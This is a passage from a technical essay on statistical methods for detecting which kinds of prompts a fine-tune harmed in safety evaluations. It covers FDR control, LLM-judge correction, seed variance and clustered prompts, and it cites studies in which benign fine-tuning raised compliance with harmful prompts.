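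An evaluator who samples ten responses to a prompt should average them and give the test one number per prompt, because the ten responses are not independent cases. Miller also advises against trying to remove the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are. Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. At temperature zero, the model would always succeed on a prompt where it had a 60% chance and always fail on one where it had a 40% chance. The variance between prompts would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra responses could not reduce it. The evaluator would also be testing a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

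### Matched-pair methods that limit the FDR

Clinical researchers sometimes pair similar patients and treat one patient in each pair. Methods built for such data also use the plain difference in outcomes, and two of them limit the FDR at any sample size. Their applications don't include safety evaluations, so using them on prompts would be new.

Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas (2021), in *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries*, look for the individual pairs in which a treatment had an effect. Adapted to look for prompts that a fine-tune harmed, the procedure would

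1. show the analyst every prompt's attributes and whether its score changed, but hide the direction of the change;
2. let the analyst discard the prompt that seems least likely to have suffered harm, and then reveal its direction;
3. repeat the second step until the number of repaired prompts left, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of spoiled prompts left.

If the fine-tune has no effect on a prompt, a change in score is as likely to be a repair as a spoiled response. The number of repairs left in the pool therefore estimates how many of the spoiled responses are due to chance. In a clinical trial, randomly assigning treatment within each pair guarantees this symmetry. Prompts involve no such randomization, but if two models have the same chance of success on a prompt, their scores are interchangeable, so the symmetry should hold there too.

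The running example has too few prompts for this method. Of the 12 medication prompts whose scores changed, 9 scored worse and 3 scored better, so the ratio is (3 + 1)/9, or 44%. As with knockoffs, a 10% target means the method reports either at least ten prompts or none.

The result would also be a list of prompts rather than attributes. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, argue that such lists are hard to interpret or apply to new cases, so they test subgroups instead. Their null hypothesis is that the treatment affects nobody in the subgroup. If a fine-tune added 10 points on every prompt, every subgroup would be a correct discovery, even though no attribute would be a modifier. The method also requires subgroups that don't overlap, whereas the 500 attributes do. It could suit an evaluator who has sorted prompts into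 thirty topics and wants to know which topics the fine-tune harmed. Testing each gap and applying BH is still a more direct way to find modifiers.

### Users who meet only one model

A company can often turn live traffic into a paired evaluation by also sending a user's first message to the other model and grading both responses. This does not work for later messages, because the user wrote them in reply to one particular model. It also fails when the outcome is something the user does, such as rating the response, following its advice or coming back the next day. Double-robust estimation is useful for these outcomes.

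If the model is assigned at random, as in the tests Xie and colleagues ran at Snap, the outcome model only adds precision. Double robustness matters more for deployment logs, where people may have chosen their model or the company may have released the fine-tuned one to paying customers first. The evaluator then has to estimate the propensity score, and unmeasured confounding is still possible.

Matching lets an evaluator calculate how strong an unrecorded cause of the choice would have to be to explain a result. Gui and colleagues measure this strength with $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the odds of treatment could differ between two matched people. Suppose an evaluator pairs each user of the fine-tuned model with a similar user of the original. In the medication slice, 12 pairs have different outcomes, and the user of the original model did better in 9 of them. If the model made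 no difference and the two users in each pair were equally likely to get either one, the original's user would do better in 9 or more of the 12 pairs with probability 0.07. With $\Gamma = 2$, the chance that the user with the better outcome had the original model could be as high as 2/3 in every pair, which would raise that probability to 0.39. Matching works best on a short list of attributes, because almost no two users share the same 500 answers. In simulations by Duan and colleagues, pairing lost its advantage as paired members became less alike.

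### A judge for every response and people for some

Double robustness is also useful in an ordinary paired evaluation when human grading is expensive. An automated judge, usually another language model, scores every response, and people grade a random sample. The human scores are the outcome, and they are missing for every response outside the sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats the judge as the outcome model and the probability of a human check as the propensity score. The evaluator sets that probability, so it is known exactly, and the estimate stays valid no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

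Let $J$ be the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt according to the judge, $H$ the difference according to people, and $\pi$ the probability of a check. With $C = 1$ for a checked prompt and 0 otherwise, the pseudo-outcome is

$$\hat\varphi = J + \frac{C}{\pi}(H - J).$$

An unchecked prompt keeps the judge's difference. If one prompt in ten is checked, each checked prompt gets the judge's difference plus ten times the judge's error, because it also represents nine unchecked prompts.

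Suppose both models answer 2,000 prompts, 400 of which mention medication. On those 400, the judge finds 60 repairs and 80 spoiled responses, an effect of −5 points. People check both responses for 40 of the 400 prompts. The difference between their two grades is one lower than the judge's on five prompts, one higher on one, and the same on the other 34. These errors add up to −4. Each checked prompt has a weight of 10, so the correction is −40 over 400 prompts, or −10 points, and the corrected effect is −15 points. Its standard error is about 6 points, compared with about 8 for the 40 human checks alone and under 3 if people had graded all 400. The evaluator can compute $\hat\varphi$ for all 2,000 prompts and test every attribute as before. A judge that is too lenient about one topic would not create a false gap, because the human checks correct for the leniency on that topic too.

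How much human work this saves depends on $R^2$, the share of the variance in human scores that the judge's scores predict. To match the precision of $n^*$ human ratings, a study needs at least $n^*(1 - R^2)$ human ratings, even with unlimited judge scores. In Kim's example, $R^2$ is 0.70 and the goal is the precision of 200 human ratings, so the minimum is 60. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 human ratings are enough.

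An $R^2$ of 0.70 may be optimistic for the difference between two similar models. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with people on which of two chatbot responses was better in 68.34% of comparisons. If each side wins about half the time, that implies an $R^2$ of 0.13, and an evaluator using the model's predictions would still need at least 173 human ratings to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. Judging whether a model refused is probably easier than judging which of two responses people will prefer, so an evaluator should measure $R^2$ on a pilot sample of differences before using it to plan an evaluation.

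Small slices may have very few checks. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests this kind of design on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. It uses human labels for a random 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons, so a slice with a tenth of those comparisons would have four or five human labels. The evaluator can check some slices more often, as long as each prompt's weight uses that prompt's own probability of being checked. In the medication example, checking 20% of the medication prompts and 7.5% of the others still takes 200 checks. If the judge errs equally often on both kinds of prompt, the standard error of the gap falls from about 7 points to about 6.

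The evaluator has to set the probability of checking each response, and none of these probabilities can be zero. If reviewers instead check whichever responses look suspicious to them, those probabilities are unknown, and the evaluator has to estimate a propensity score.

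## Are false discoveries controlled when attributes outnumber prompts?

False discoveries are mostly controlled if the evaluator uses the marginal definition of a modifier. Each test then compares the average effect inside a slice with the average effect outside it. Adding attributes doesn't change either average. It only makes the p-value cutoff stricter, which causes some trouble with small slices and overlapping attributes.

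Under the conditional definition, false discoveries are not controlled unless the evaluator adds an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the 200 prompts. The test has to establish whether "mentions medication" still helps predict the effect once the other 499 attributes are known. But 499 attributes can usually fit the effects on 200 prompts perfectly, even if they are unrelated to those effects.

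### How other attributes can stand in for the missing one

A tiny invented evaluation with three prompts and four attributes has the same problem.

| Prompt | Medication | Korean | Nurse | Long | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fine-tune spoils the response exactly when the prompt mentions medication, so a weight of −1 on medication explains all three effects. But this formula, which leaves medication out, explains them just as well:

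$$\text{effect} = -\text{Korean} + \text{nurse} - 2 \times \text{long}$$

It gives −1 for prompt A, −1 for prompt B and 0 for prompt C. Weighted sums of the columns for Korean, nurse and long can reproduce any three effects, not just those in the table, because the columns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the other two. Likewise, 200 linearly independent columns can reproduce any 200 effects, including pure noise.

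A list of 500 generated attributes will usually contain 200 independent columns, unless some prompts have identical answers for every attribute or a great many attributes duplicate one another. A regression then fits the 200 effects perfectly with or without medication. The same is true of every other attribute whose removal still leaves 200 independent columns. A perfect fit also leaves no error from which to calculate a standard error. Checking the regressions on held-out prompts would show that a perfect fit can predict badly, but not which of the many perfect fits was right.

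Models that allow interactions have this problem with far fewer attributes. They can fit a separate effect for every prompt as soon as no two prompts share all their answers, and 20 yes/no attributes already allow about a million combinations of answers. To isolate the effect of the medication attribute without assuming a form for the CATE, the evaluator would need pairs of prompts that differ only on that attribute. A sample of 200 prompts with 500 attributes will contain hardly any such pairs, although the evaluator could write some for a few attributes of special interest.

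### Assumptions that restore a conditional test

Software will still return an answer, because methods like the lasso have a rule for choosing among the perfect fits. With a very small penalty, the lasso picks the fit whose weights have the smallest total size. In the example, it would choose medication, with a total of 1, over the alternative, with a total of 4. That is the right choice if the effect depends on only a few attributes, an assumption called sparsity.

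Even when few attributes modify the effect, the lasso's list is reliable only if those attributes don't predict the irrelevant ones too well. Suppose that two topics both raise the effect, that being a nurse doesn't change it, and that the best prediction of "the user is a nurse" gives each topic a weight of 0.6 (with all attributes on a common scale), for a total of 1.2. When such a sum exceeds 1, the lasso can't be relied on to leave out the irrelevant attribute, however many prompts there are. The irrepresentable condition requires these sums to stay below 1.

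Another option is to learn how the attributes are related from ungraded prompts, as knockoffs do. With 100,000 ungraded prompts, the other 499 attributes can't reproduce the medication labels by chance, so the evaluator can use them to estimate each prompt's probability of mentioning medication. The evaluator then redraws the medication labels thousands of times with those probabilities and checks whether the real labels are more closely related to the effects than the redrawn ones are. This test is valid with any number of attributes if the probabilities are right. Like knockoffs, it has almost no power if the other attributes nearly determine whether a prompt mentions medication.

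Grouping attributes also helps, but only if it shortens the whole list. Dropping a group of 25 attributes from the regression leaves 475, which is still enough to fit every effect exactly. Merging the 500 attributes into 30 broader ones, such as "concerns health", leaves an ordinary regression with 169 spare observations for estimating the error. The evaluator can then test whether health matters given the other 29 attributes, but can't tell whether medication, symptoms or another aspect of health is responsible.

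Causal stability selection relies instead on an assumption about how often the selector picks irrelevant attributes, and its bound on false positives formally holds for any number of attributes and prompts. There is little evidence on how well the method works with many attributes. The 34 settings that Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi simulated had at most one attribute for every five observations, whereas the evaluator has five attributes for every two prompts. No published simulation of causal stability selection appears to have more attributes than observations.

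Causal stability selection combines results across penalties with a rule from Melikechi and Miller's *Integrated path stability selection* (2024). They designed it for outcomes that the analyst observes directly, which suits a paired evaluation. Its bounds on false positives are orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier versions of stability selection, so it finds more real attributes at the same limit on false positives. Before using it on 500 attributes, an evaluator could test it on the real attribute table with simulated effects, to see how often it reports attributes that those effects don't depend on.

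### Small slices and very small p-values

Linear dependence is no obstacle to a marginal test, but the normal approximation can be badly wrong at p-values near the cutoff of 0.0002.

Suppose a slice in the running example has only five prompts, and the fine-tune repaired the responses to four and left the fifth unchanged. The gap between the slice and the other 195 prompts is 81 points. The usual standard error is 18 points, which gives a $z$ statistic of about 4.4 and a p-value of about 0.00001, well below the cutoff. But among all the ways of choosing five of the 200 prompts, about 0.18% give a gap at least that large in either direction. The p-value from shuffling the labels is therefore 0.0018, about 200 times larger, and the slice doesn't pass. The standard error was too small because it came partly from five nearly identical values.

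The error is much smaller for a slice of 40. Using a $t$ distribution to account for uncertainty in the standard error raises a p-value of 0.0002 to roughly 0.0004. That increase would still be enough to keep a borderline attribute off the list.

For a paired evaluation, shuffling is the simplest remedy. About 100,000 shuffles would be sensible for 500 attributes, because 1,000 can't produce a p-value below about 0.001. Shuffling also tests a slightly stronger null hypothesis, that the changes in score are completely unrelated to the slice. If the fine-tune repairs and spoils more responses in one slice than elsewhere, but has the same average effect, the test can reject too often. An evaluator could guard against this by computing the $z$ statistic on each shuffle instead of the raw gap.

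### Overlapping attributes and the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee

Even with perfect p-values, BH has its usual guarantee only if the tests are independent or positively dependent. Roughly, positive dependence means that a low p-value for one irrelevant attribute never makes low p-values for other attributes less likely. Two-sided tests may not meet this condition, because a low p-value can come from a large positive or negative gap, and these shift the estimated gap for an overlapping attribute in opposite directions.

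BH can exceed its FDR target in two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed estimates. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, proved this with a counterexample found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. Many statisticians had believed for about twenty years that no correlation between the estimates could cause such a failure. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls, and one hidden factor moves all the estimates. When the factor is low, the null estimates become more extreme and the real signals get stronger. BH then rejects more hypotheses and loosens its cutoff just when the null p-values are lowest. With a 1% target and enough tests, the FDR exceeds 1.04%.

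An excess of 0.04 points hardly matters in practice, but the variation around the average is more worrying. Dobriban's calculations imply that the false share is about 0.6% when the hidden factor is near its mean but at least 38% when it is three to four standard deviations above the mean. False findings among overlapping attributes tend to occur together, so the false share in the list from any one dataset can be much higher than the target.

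Mathematicians have also worked out how bad the average itself could get. The oldest limit, which holds under any dependence, multiplies the target by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{500}$, or about 6.8. For 500 tests with a 10% target, it allows an FDR of up to 68%. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proves a limit that doesn't grow with the number of tests, as long as the estimates for the irrelevant attributes are jointly normal. For a target of $q$ and two-sided tests, the FDR is at most

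$$eq\left\{1 + \log\frac{1}{eq}\right\}$$

when $eq$ is below 1, where $e$ is about 2.718. With a 10% target this is 63%, only slightly better than the older limit for 500 attributes, but it stays at 63% for 50,000 attributes. When no attribute is a modifier, Wei's limit is simply $eq$, so the chance of reporting anything is at most 27%.

These limits are worst cases, and known examples are much closer to the target. Wei calculates that the FDR for 200 correlated two-sided tests, 199 of them true nulls, is within 0.05 percentage points of a 5% target. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) shows that for one-sided tests, this kind of excess can occur only if some estimates are negatively correlated. Attributes that exclude each other, such as "in Korean" and "in English", produce negative correlations, so an evaluator who tests only for harm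 can't rule out the excess.

The most relevant evidence comes from a test on real prompts, in which Repantis and colleagues shuffled a model's errors among questions. With a 10% target and up to 41 overlapping attributes, BH flagged at least one attribute only 5% to 7% of the time. An evaluator can run the same check by shuffling the 200 changes in score, keeping the attribute table intact, and counting how often BH flags any attribute. This test covers only the case where no attribute matters.

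### Simulations with more attributes than observations

Boileau and colleagues tested their slopes on simulated data with 500 independent attributes, five of which modified the effect. They generated 200 datasets at each of five sizes, from 125 observations to 2,000, and applied BH with a 5% target. The FDR was close to 5% at every size. Two methods that fitted a lasso and counted every attribute the lasso kept as a discovery had FDRs near 75%, and more data didn't lower them.

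The 5% is good evidence that having more attributes than observations need not cause false discoveries under the marginal definition. The 75% is weaker evidence against the lasso methods than it seems, because they had no FDR target and are mainly meant to estimate the CATE. If a lasso selects five real modifiers and 15 irrelevant attributes, 75% of its selections are false, even though it correctly left out 480 of the 495 irrelevant attributes. In an earlier paper that used the same two comparison methods, Boileau and colleagues chose the lasso's penalty by cross-validation, which favors accurate prediction and tends to keep some irrelevant attributes.

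Their designs with correlated attributes gave less tidy results:

| Design | Observations | FDR of the slopes with BH (5% target) | FDR of the lasso methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 independent attributes, treatment not random | 125 to 2,000 | Near 5% throughout | About 75% |
| 100 weakly correlated attributes, treatment not random, relative effects | 125 to 2,000 | One-step: reliably within 5% from 500 observations; TML: above 5% throughout | About 75% |
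| 300 attributes in correlated blocks of ten, random treatment | 125 to 2,000 | TML: 5%; one-step: about 10% at 125 and 250, falling to 5% by 2,000 | 70% to 90% |

The last row most closely resembles a live test that assigns users by coin flip. With more attributes than users, one of the two estimators had a false discovery rate twice its target. Boileau and colleagues suggest that the lasso methods did badly in the middle row because the attributes violated the irrepresentable condition. That seems unlikely, since no two attributes in that row had a correlation above 0.1 and the same methods did equally badly with independent attributes. The choice of penalty is a more likely cause.

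The 2022 paper simulated 500 attributes (genes), with correlations taken from colorectal tumours, in samples of 125, 250 or 500 patients. It warns that BH does not guarantee FDR control for attributes this correlated, but reports that testing the slopes nearly met the 5% target in the larger samples. This result is hard to interpret because the simulation may not have matched its printed description. As described, each patient belonged to one of two hidden subgroups, and every gene's average was −1 in one subgroup and +1 in the other. All 500 genes would then be correlated with the four real modifiers and have non-zero slopes. A marginal test should therefore select nearly all of them, but testing the slopes excluded almost every irrelevant gene.

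None of these simulations closely resembles a safety evaluation. Every attribute was normally distributed, so the simulations did not test rare yes/no attributes, for which the normal approximation is worst. The signals were also very strong. In the design with 500 attributes, the modifiers explained about 99% of the variation in individual effects, while medication explains about 2.5% of the variation in score changes in the running example.

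### Why other simulations found that BH fails

Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi reached a seemingly opposite conclusion under easier conditions. They simulated 1,000 observations with 100 attributes, ten of them modifiers, and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring attributes. With a target of 10% or more, BH had an FDR above 50%. The FDR for knockoffs rose above 70% at lenient targets, and about 80% of the attributes the lasso selected were false discoveries. Causal stability selection kept its FDR at or below the target, and it found about 85% of the modifiers when the target was 10%.

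Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a false discovery. Suppose that BH selects all ten modifiers and both immediate neighbours of each, for a total of 30 attributes. Under the conditional definition, which Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi use, 20 of the 30 (67%) are false discoveries. Under the marginal definition none are, because an attribute that has a correlation of 0.5 with a modifier will usually have a real slope of its own. Boileau and colleagues' 500 attributes were independent, so the same attributes were irrelevant under both definitions.

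The other cause is the data given to the rival methods. Boileau and colleagues compute slopes from double-robust pseudo-outcomes, which contain each user's own score. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi ran BH, knockoffs and the lasso on effects predicted by a fitted model. As in the earlier example of users who mention travel, a coincidence the model has learned then appears in every prediction. It will be highly significant in a test on 1,000 such predictions, because the test does not account for the uncertainty in the model's weights. Knockoffs fail for a similar reason. The model made its predictions from the real attributes, not the copies, so any real attribute with a nonzero weight has an advantage over its copy.

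With the true CATE, the lasso found all ten modifiers with very few false ones, and knockoffs worked well at targets above 10%, so their earlier failures must have come mainly from the predicted effects. BH still exceeded its target, which is consistent with the difference in definitions. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi didn't test the procedure that Boileau and colleagues propose, so their results don't show that it fails by its own standard.

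A paired evaluation doesn't require predicted effects, so only the difference in definitions remains. The results with the true CATE are still too optimistic for this setting, because observed differences contain noise that the true CATE does not.

The definition can matter a lot in real data, even when observations are plentiful. In the study of smoking and birthweight, three of the 15 attributes were significant at the 5% level when Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi tested each alone, and none were when they put all 15 into one regression. Some of these attributes were highly correlated, such as the mother's being white and the father's being white (0.85). In the bowel-cancer trial, the joint regression found more significant attributes than the separate tests did, six of 30 compared with two.

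### How large a gap can 200 prompts reveal?

Limiting false discoveries is easy for a method that rarely reports anything, so the evaluator also needs to know the power. Suppose that 40 of 200 prompts are in the slice and that changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the gap is

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{160}} = 0.088,$$

or 8.8 points. A p-value of 0.0002 corresponds to 3.72 standard errors, so a lone finding among 500 attributes must have an estimated gap of about 33 points. (The running example's standard deviation is closer to 0.51, which gives the earlier figure of 34.) If the true gap were exactly 33 points, sampling error would put the estimate below the cutoff half the time. For 80% power the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 40 points. JANUS needed differences nearly as large, 36 to 37 points, in audits of 150 and 160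 questions.

Let $s$ be the share of prompts in the slice, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, $\delta$ the true gap and $z$ the number of standard errors at the cutoff. The number of prompts needed for 80% power is then

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2 (z + 0.84)^2}{s(1-s)\,\delta^2}.$$

The table compares a single attribute chosen in advance, with a cutoff of 0.05, with a lone finding among 500.

| True gap | Power with 200 prompts, one attribute | Power with 200 prompts, 500 attributes | Prompts for 80% power, one attribute | Prompts for 80% power, 500 attributes |
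|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 0.5% | 1,230 | 3,250 |
| 20 points | 62% | 7% | 310 | 810 |
| 30 points | 92% | 37% | 140 | 360 |
| 40 points | 99% | 79% | 80 | 200 |

The evaluator would miss a true gap of 20 points, as large as the one for medication, 93% of the time. Even if ten attributes had such gaps, the evaluation would report fewer than one of them on average. When a 20-point gap does pass, its estimate is at least 33 points, so the report will overstate it by at least 13 points.

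Stronger protection against overlapping attributes reduces power relatively little. Dividing the FDR target by 6.8 restores BH's guarantee under any dependence between the tests, provided the p-values are valid. This stricter target raises the estimated gap needed for a lone finding from about 33 points to 37, and the number of prompts needed to detect a 10-point gap from 3,250 to about 3,940.

The number of prompts needed depends more on the share of them in the slice than on the number of attributes tested. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 4,070 prompts with 5,000 attributes, only a quarter more than with 500, and about 2,420 with 50. With 500 attributes, it takes about 2,080 prompts if half of them are in the slice, but about 26,500 if only 2% are. If a rare kind of user is the main concern, an evaluator will therefore gain more power by writing more prompts for that slice than by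 shortening the list of attributes.

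## Can a statistically sound finding still be wrong about the fine-tune?

Yes, because a p-value accounts only for chance in which prompts the evaluator sampled. It assumes that the scores are right, that the prompts are independent and, if the claim is about a training method, that the tested model is typical of that method. When one of these assumptions fails, a larger sample can make a wrong answer look more certain.

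Two large studies of safety by slice ran into these problems. Both measured the accidental damage from training models on harmless data rather than the effects of a safety fine-tune, but the same measurement problems apply to both.

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless training examples from English into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They then gave each model the 440 harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, in English and in the language of its training data. They also varied the training settings, and evaluated 357 models in total. Training in Portuguese made Gemma-3-4B comply with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese. In English, the same model generally complied less often after training in another language, so an English-only test would have missed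 this increase.

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four larger models on ordinary conversations, using four methods that train only a small number of parameters. They tested 235 of the resulting models on 330 harmful prompts, 30 in each of 11 hazard categories. The share of safe responses fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. But it changed significantly in five categories, rising for malware and falling for child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy violations.

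### One training run is one instance of a recipe

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which developers control with a number called the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data. This produced 100 checkpoints, and training Llama on its own answers produced another 50.

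In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of SORRY-Bench prompts under one seed and 82% under another, with the same data and settings. Part of this spread came from randomness in the responses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that an evaluation with one response per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. But results still differed between seeds when Fraser and colleagues removed that randomness by setting the temperature to zero.

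The finding that fine-tuning on these datasets lowers safety appeared with every seed. Claims that one method is safer than another depend more on the seed. The range of five normally distributed results averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4. With that much variation, two equally safe methods tested with one run each would differ by more than 5.5 points about a third of the time.

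A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release harms Korean speakers can test that one checkpoint. A claim that the training method harms Korean speakers requires several runs. Suppose the gap between two slices varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $\nu$, and the choice of prompts gives it a standard error of $s$. As an estimate for the method, the average gap over $R$ runs has a standard error of

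$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{R}}.$$

In the running example, $s$ is about 9 points. If $\nu$ is 6 points, the total standard error for one run is about 11 points, and the 20-point medication gap is no longer significant at the 5% level. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce $s$ to about 3 points, but the total standard error would still be about 7.

A model's score on one slice can vary more between runs than its average score does. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed lowered its average score from 76.2 to 68.7 and its logic score from 56.2 to 35.6. According to the paper, detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

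The remedy is to repeat the training, measure the gap in each run and test whether the average gap differs from zero. If five runs gave gaps of −20, −9, −14, −25 and −7 points on the same prompts, the average would be −15, the standard error across runs 3.4 and the p-value about 0.01. This test accounts for chance in training but not in the choice of prompts. Five runs are also too few to screen 500 attributes, because a p-value of 0.0002 would require an average gap of 13 standard errors. An evaluator would do better to screen the attributes on one checkpoint, then repeat the training and test only the few that pass.

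Both main studies trained each setting three times and averaged the results. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of three runs still has a standard error of 2.3 points.

Deliberate training choices can matter more than the random seed. Hawkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B on Hindi data at two strengths, and the strength determined whether training did more harm on English or Hindi prompts. The weaker training raised compliance by 14.6 points on English prompts and 26.7 on Hindi prompts, while the stronger training raised it by 46.6 on English and 25.4 on Hindi.

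### A judge that makes more mistakes in one slice

Suppose a fine-tune raises the share of acceptable responses from 60% to 80% in both English and Korean, and an automated judge grades English more accurately than Korean. Let $q_1$ be the share of acceptable responses that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of unacceptable responses that it rejects.

| Language | True rates | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Rates according to the judge | Effect according to the judge |
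|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% → 80% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 59% → 77% | +18 points |
| Korean | 60% → 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 60% → 70% | +10 points |

Language now looks like an effect modifier, with a gap of 8 points, although the true effects are equal. The original model's rates are nearly the same in both languages, so the evaluator would see no sign of a problem in them. With 5,000 prompts, half in each language, the p-value for this false gap would typically be below 0.0001.

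If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge reports $q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$. Subtracting the original model's rate from the fine-tuned model's gives

$$\text{measured effect} = (q_1 + q_0 - 1) \times \text{true effect}.$$

The multiplier is 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Korean. Dividing each measured effect by its multiplier recovers the true 20 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a similar correction to a single model's score, estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ from human-graded responses. To compare slices, the evaluator needs human grades in each slice.

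This formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the judge's accuracy may differ between them, which can create an apparent effect where none exists. High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the bias in a comparison depends on whether the judge overrates or underrates one group more than the other (*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, 2026).

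How often judges agree with people varies by language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), they agreed on more than 85% of responses in most languages, but agreement in Igbo was lower and more variable.

Fine-tuning can also produce responses that the judge tends to mislabel. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, marked many of these responses as unsafe, although a single letter gives a criminal no help. The share of responses marked unsafe rose from 27% to 49% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 7% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter one. If a fine-tune made a model incoherent only in Korean, this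 judge's labels could suggest that the model had become less safe for Korean speakers when it had actually become less capable.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to another language model, because incoherent text tends to score high. An evaluator could also read a sample from each slice and count nonsense separately from harmful answers.

Hawkins and colleagues machine-translated non-English responses into English before the judge read them. Reviewers who checked samples found 91% to 99% of the translations accurate in six languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. The researchers expected this to matter little, because even a rough translation usually shows whether a model complied.

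Errors in translating responses may have affected one finding. In two of the six models, compliance increased more after training in languages with more text online. Both results came from tests in the training language, where responses had to be translated back into English. The English tests showed no significant relationship. Irish has the least text online of the nine languages, and bad translation would shrink the measured change in Irish, which could produce the same pattern. Poor training data could also produce it, since 17% of the sampled Irish examples were mistranslated.

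Taraghi and colleagues checked their judge, Llama Guard 2, by having GPT-4.1 grade 19,800 of the same responses. The training methods ranked in the same order with both judges, but the gap in unsafe responses between the safest and least safe of the four main methods was about 20 points with Llama Guard and 17 with GPT-4.1. The comparison covered training methods and base models, not hazard categories, so it doesn't show whether the five significant changes depend on the judge.

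### Prompts that share a source

Two hundred prompts carry less information if the evaluator made them by filling in 40 templates with five variations each. A fine-tune that spoils one variation will often spoil the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard formula for the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

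Here $m$ is the average number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores from the same template. If the changes in score have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 prompts count as about 67 independent prompts. If every variation of a template has the same attribute, the standard error of the medication gap rises from about 9 points to 15, and the p-value for a 20-point gap rises to about 0.2.

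Clustered standard errors make this adjustment without a separate estimate of $\rho$. A cluster is a group of related prompts, such as all those from one template. To adapt Miller's formula for paired differences to a gap between slices, the evaluator

1. subtracts the slice's average from the change in score on each prompt inside it, and divides by the number of prompts inside;
2. does the same for prompts outside the slice, using their own average and number, and reverses the sign;
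3. adds up the results within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares and takes the square root.

Clustered standard errors add the contributions of prompts from the same template before squaring them. If two such prompts each contribute 0.1, the squared total is 0.04, whereas treating them as independent would give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If they contribute 0.1 and −0.1, the total is zero, which is why comparing translations of the same questions can make the estimated gap between languages more precise. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, clustered standard errors for a single model's score averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones.

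*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that even clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and the medication slice would have only eight templates. If a slice comes from a single template or dataset, you can't estimate from its prompts how much the results would differ with another source. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small evaluations with grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. A simpler test is to shuffle the medication labels among whole templates instead of individual prompts.

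Writing more variations of each prompt template does little to reduce the standard error. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) has 100 templates with 20 variations each. Going from 10 variations to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%, and adding more could reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving it would take about 400 templates. In nearly all its analyses, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts paraphrases and repeated responses in the same cluster as the original prompt.

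Fine-tuned models can form clusters too. Taraghi and colleagues tested whether safety changed across as many as 88 combinations of model and training setting, but these came from only four base models. If results from the same base model had a correlation of 0.3, the 88 combinations would count as about 12 independent ones for a claim about models in general. All of them answered the same 30 prompts in each category, so adding more models couldn't show whether the results hold for other prompts about fraud or malware.

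### Percentage points and ratios

Four results from Hawkins and colleagues for Gemma-3-1B show how the choice of scale can create or remove an effect modifier. Each rate is the share of harmful prompts the model complied with.

| Training language | Prompt language | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
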